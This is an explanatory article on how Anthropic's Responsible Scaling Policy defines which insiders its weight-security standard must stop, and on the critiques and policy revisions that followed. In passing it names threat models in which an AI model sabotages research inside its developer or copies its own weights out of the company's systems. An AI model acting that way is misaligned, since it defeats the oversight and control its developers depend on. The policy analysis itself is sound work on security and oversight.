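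The broadest goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. These are meant to harden Anthropic's systems against attempts to steal weights or tamper with training. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. It redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences, but it gives every full-time employee the complete version, so a dishonest employee can read the redacted parts.

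## Which insiders Anthropic's policy promises to stop

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had rewritten a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy about which staff the standard must stop from stealing model weights. The footnote had covered almost everyone, but the new version left out anyone who has access to the systems that handle the weights or can ask for it.

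### The footnote before and after

Anthropic wants ASL-3 to leave it "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal model weights. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), these attackers were in scope:

- hacktivists;
- criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups;
- terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- Anthropic's own employees;
- state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

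Anthropic excluded from scope state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. It expected further tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm either kind of attacker could already do.

In a footnote to the entry for employees in version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both lists of attackers word for word but narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated and all state-compromised insiders. It defines a basic insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights". Anyone who has permanent access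 or can request temporary access counts as a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill.

Read literally, both definitions cover an engineer who could request access but has not yet done so. The second presumably takes precedence. If the first did, most engineers would count as basic insiders most of the time, because two-party control leaves them without access between requests.

Excluding state-compromised insiders changed less than it seems to, because version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that work through an insider. The bigger change was that on 14 May Anthropic dropped its promise to stop an engineer with access from stealing the weights for money or out of a grudge.

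RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same attackers as ASL-3, but it makes no exception for employees who work with the weights. ASL-3 therefore covers fewer insiders than SL3. Anthropic has controls that hinder its engineers, including two-party control, but it no longer promises that they are enough to stop one of them.

### Five people under the 2.2 text

| Person | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
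| A recruiter in the hiring team who cannot request access to the weights | Yes | Basic insider |
| An engineer who can request access | No | Sophisticated insider |
| The same engineer, coerced by a foreign government | No | Sophisticated and state-compromised |
| A criminal gang using the engineer's account | Yes | Criminal groups are in scope however they get in |
| A technician at a cloud company that runs Claude | Disputed | Depends on whether cloud staff are insiders |

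The policy also wouldn't cover the recruiter if a foreign government had recruited or planted them. Anthropic would rarely know this at the time, so in practice it has to apply the same controls to every recruiter.

Awkwardly, Anthropic promises to stop the gang from misusing the engineer's account but does not promise to stop the engineer from doing the same things with it.

The technician is the hardest to classify. If only Anthropic's staff are insiders, a technician who steals the weights on an employer's orders belongs to a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, but the list has no obvious entry for one who acts alone. If cloud staff are also insiders, a technician with access to the machines is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to document how models meet the standard on a partner's machines, but that requirement does not define who counts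 as an insider there.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its log of policy changes. Its explanation, in the version 2.2 changelog, starts with the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address.

The first is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thinks this becomes a mass danger when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards. It considers a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards for almost any request, more likely to cause this than a theft. Anyone can post a jailbreak online, and anyone with an account can use it until Anthropic patches it. A thief has one copy of a very large file and needs expensive hardware to run it. Anthropic added that relatively few employees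 might be able to steal the weights, too few to affect the risk significantly.

This reasoning works for a thief who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is weaker for a thief who publishes them, because anyone with enough hardware could then run the model without safeguards. Having few employees with access makes a theft less likely, but one employee would be enough, and the consequences would be just as serious.

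The second danger is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company wrote that the threat here is mostly the AI itself sabotaging work inside the company. This requires no theft, so it is unclear why Anthropic demanded a standard against weight theft at this threshold. The same controls might hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of Anthropic's systems, but the company's explanation does not mention this.

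### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He doubted that it was minor, since Anthropic had not said how many employees the change excluded or what "systems that process model weights" meant. He guessed that the phrase covers everyone who can work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff at an AI company.

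He also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against cybercrime groups while excluding these employees from the threats it aims to stop, because such groups commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He thought the exclusion weakened oversight too. Employees who know about security can judge their company's defences by asking themselves how they would steal the weights, but if the company doesn't aim to stop them, finding a way no longer shows that it has broken a promise.

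On weapons, Greenblatt argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that the copy might then spread widely and grow more dangerous as people learned to get more out of it.

Greenblatt thought Anthropic's case was weakest on automated research. A stolen model that can do a junior researcher's job could speed up a less careful rival. ASL-3 security would also have to be enough for every later model until the next research threshold, where Anthropic planned to require at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states. Version 2.2 set that threshold at two years of average progress in a single year. Anthropic put average progress at a 35-fold yearly increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. Greenblatt estimated that AI might be speeding up research about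 fivefold before Anthropic had to move to ASL-4. He wanted the junior-researcher threshold to trigger ASL-4 instead.

Greenblatt's last objection was to the timing. Once Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3, version 2.2 required the company to apply the standard or use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it could do neither, it had to delete the weights. Greenblatt suspected that the security Anthropic had ready for Opus 4 met the new footnote but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaking its policy until the policy changed.

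Greenblatt also gave innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. It might have found a gap during a late assessment and covered it temporarily. Or it might have decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Greenblatt hoped this was not the case, because the decision would then have come about a week before release. The policy's changelog gives no date for that decision, so the timing is a reason to ask questions but does not show a breach.

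Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters less at the weapons threshold, and he did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a serious danger in itself. He thought most other AI companies had worse policies, and he gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes. His main complaint was that outsiders had to trust that the company was complying with its policy.

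Anthropic appears not to have answered him in public, though part of an answer came six months later in an argument about a different group of people.

### The dispute over cloud staff

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would host Claude, as Amazon's and Google's already did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a version of a report he had sent the company a month or two earlier.

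Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, which promises to withstand corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that Claude was available in so many of the cloud companies' regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choosing. A competent team with access to that machine could then read the weights out of memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, but Habryka noted that most of what Anthropic recommended in a paper on the subject was not yet standard practice. Even so, he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

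Habryka estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this, and a roughly 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He made clear that both figures were guesses.

Clinton, by then deputy CISO, replied in a comment that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He would not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton then wrote by email that the May update addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The two answers are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without promising that they would stop insiders. But the second answers the concern only if a cloud company's staff count as insiders.

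Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended that reading. He cited guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to support a broad definition of "insider" based on authorised access. He argued that people with such access are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its present abilities. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups.

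Habryka called this an extreme stretch of the word. By the same logic, he wrote, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and treat that person as an excluded insider. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and none read the policy as Karnofsky did. Most had pictured 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, while Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000.

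Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders who did. Habryka replied that the footnote covers access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data-centre technician may well have without authorisation to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

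His answer narrows the group Greenblatt had asked about but reopens Habryka's charge. If the policy excludes only people authorised to access the weights, the excluded group is fairly small, and Anthropic would have to be protected against a technician or executive without that authorisation. If it excludes everyone with access to the machines, it excludes these people too, but also far more people than most readers had imagined. Karnofsky thought people who can only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not confident.

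Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to the entry for "internal employees", which suggests that the classes of insider are classes of employee. But Habryka was only about 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. Version 2.2 also lets the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer settle any unintended ambiguity, so Anthropic can adopt its own reading.

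A breach would also require that cloud staff could extract the weights, which outsiders cannot check, so the charge of non-compliance remains unproven. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording.

### What version 3 changed

The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The company has moved away from that approach and now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

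Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July 2026. It promises to "maintain or improve on" the company's ASL-3 protections for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. It no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope or defines basic and sophisticated insiders. The ASL-3 protections were never meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so maintaining them does not bring these people into scope, and the August 2026 Risk Report still left them out. For models at this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" and does not mention insiders.

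Version 3.4 also doesn't define "insider", although Anthropic had said in version 2.2 that it would aim to clear up ambiguities in the next update. One recommendation refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so the word seems to cover more than employees. Another part of the same recommendation mentions contractors, but neither part mentions cloud technicians. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 record no change to who counts as an insider, and Anthropic listed none among the policy changes in its August report. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) linked to it as the current policy.

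Anthropic used to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Because the company has grown and some of the contents are very sensitive, version 3.4 only requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. This limits what a dishonest insider can read, but it also means fewer employees can check the company's account of its own security.

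Anthropic's strongest language on insiders applies at the threshold for automated research. A developer meets it when AI could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or when progress is running at twice its normal rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that even insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use that access to significantly increase catastrophic harm. This would probably require internal rules on use, strict compartments, and monitoring that neither the most privileged engineers nor the chief executive could get around. The recommendation would therefore apply to Amodei, whom the May 2025 footnote had no reason to single out. It covers misuse and tampering as well as theft.

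Anthropic does not commit to doing this alone. For the threshold, it plans ambitious security research, the central logging in its safety roadmap, and further testing and reporting. Its firmer commitment is to delay its own development until it meets a comparable standard if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Both conditions require strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

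Zinner reported that Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Five days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

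Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The newer version measures acceleration differently, so meeting its threshold does not prove that Anthropic would have met the old one. But the protection that version 2.2 required is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A pause in releases keeps a new model from customers, but staff with access can still reach its weights on the company's servers.
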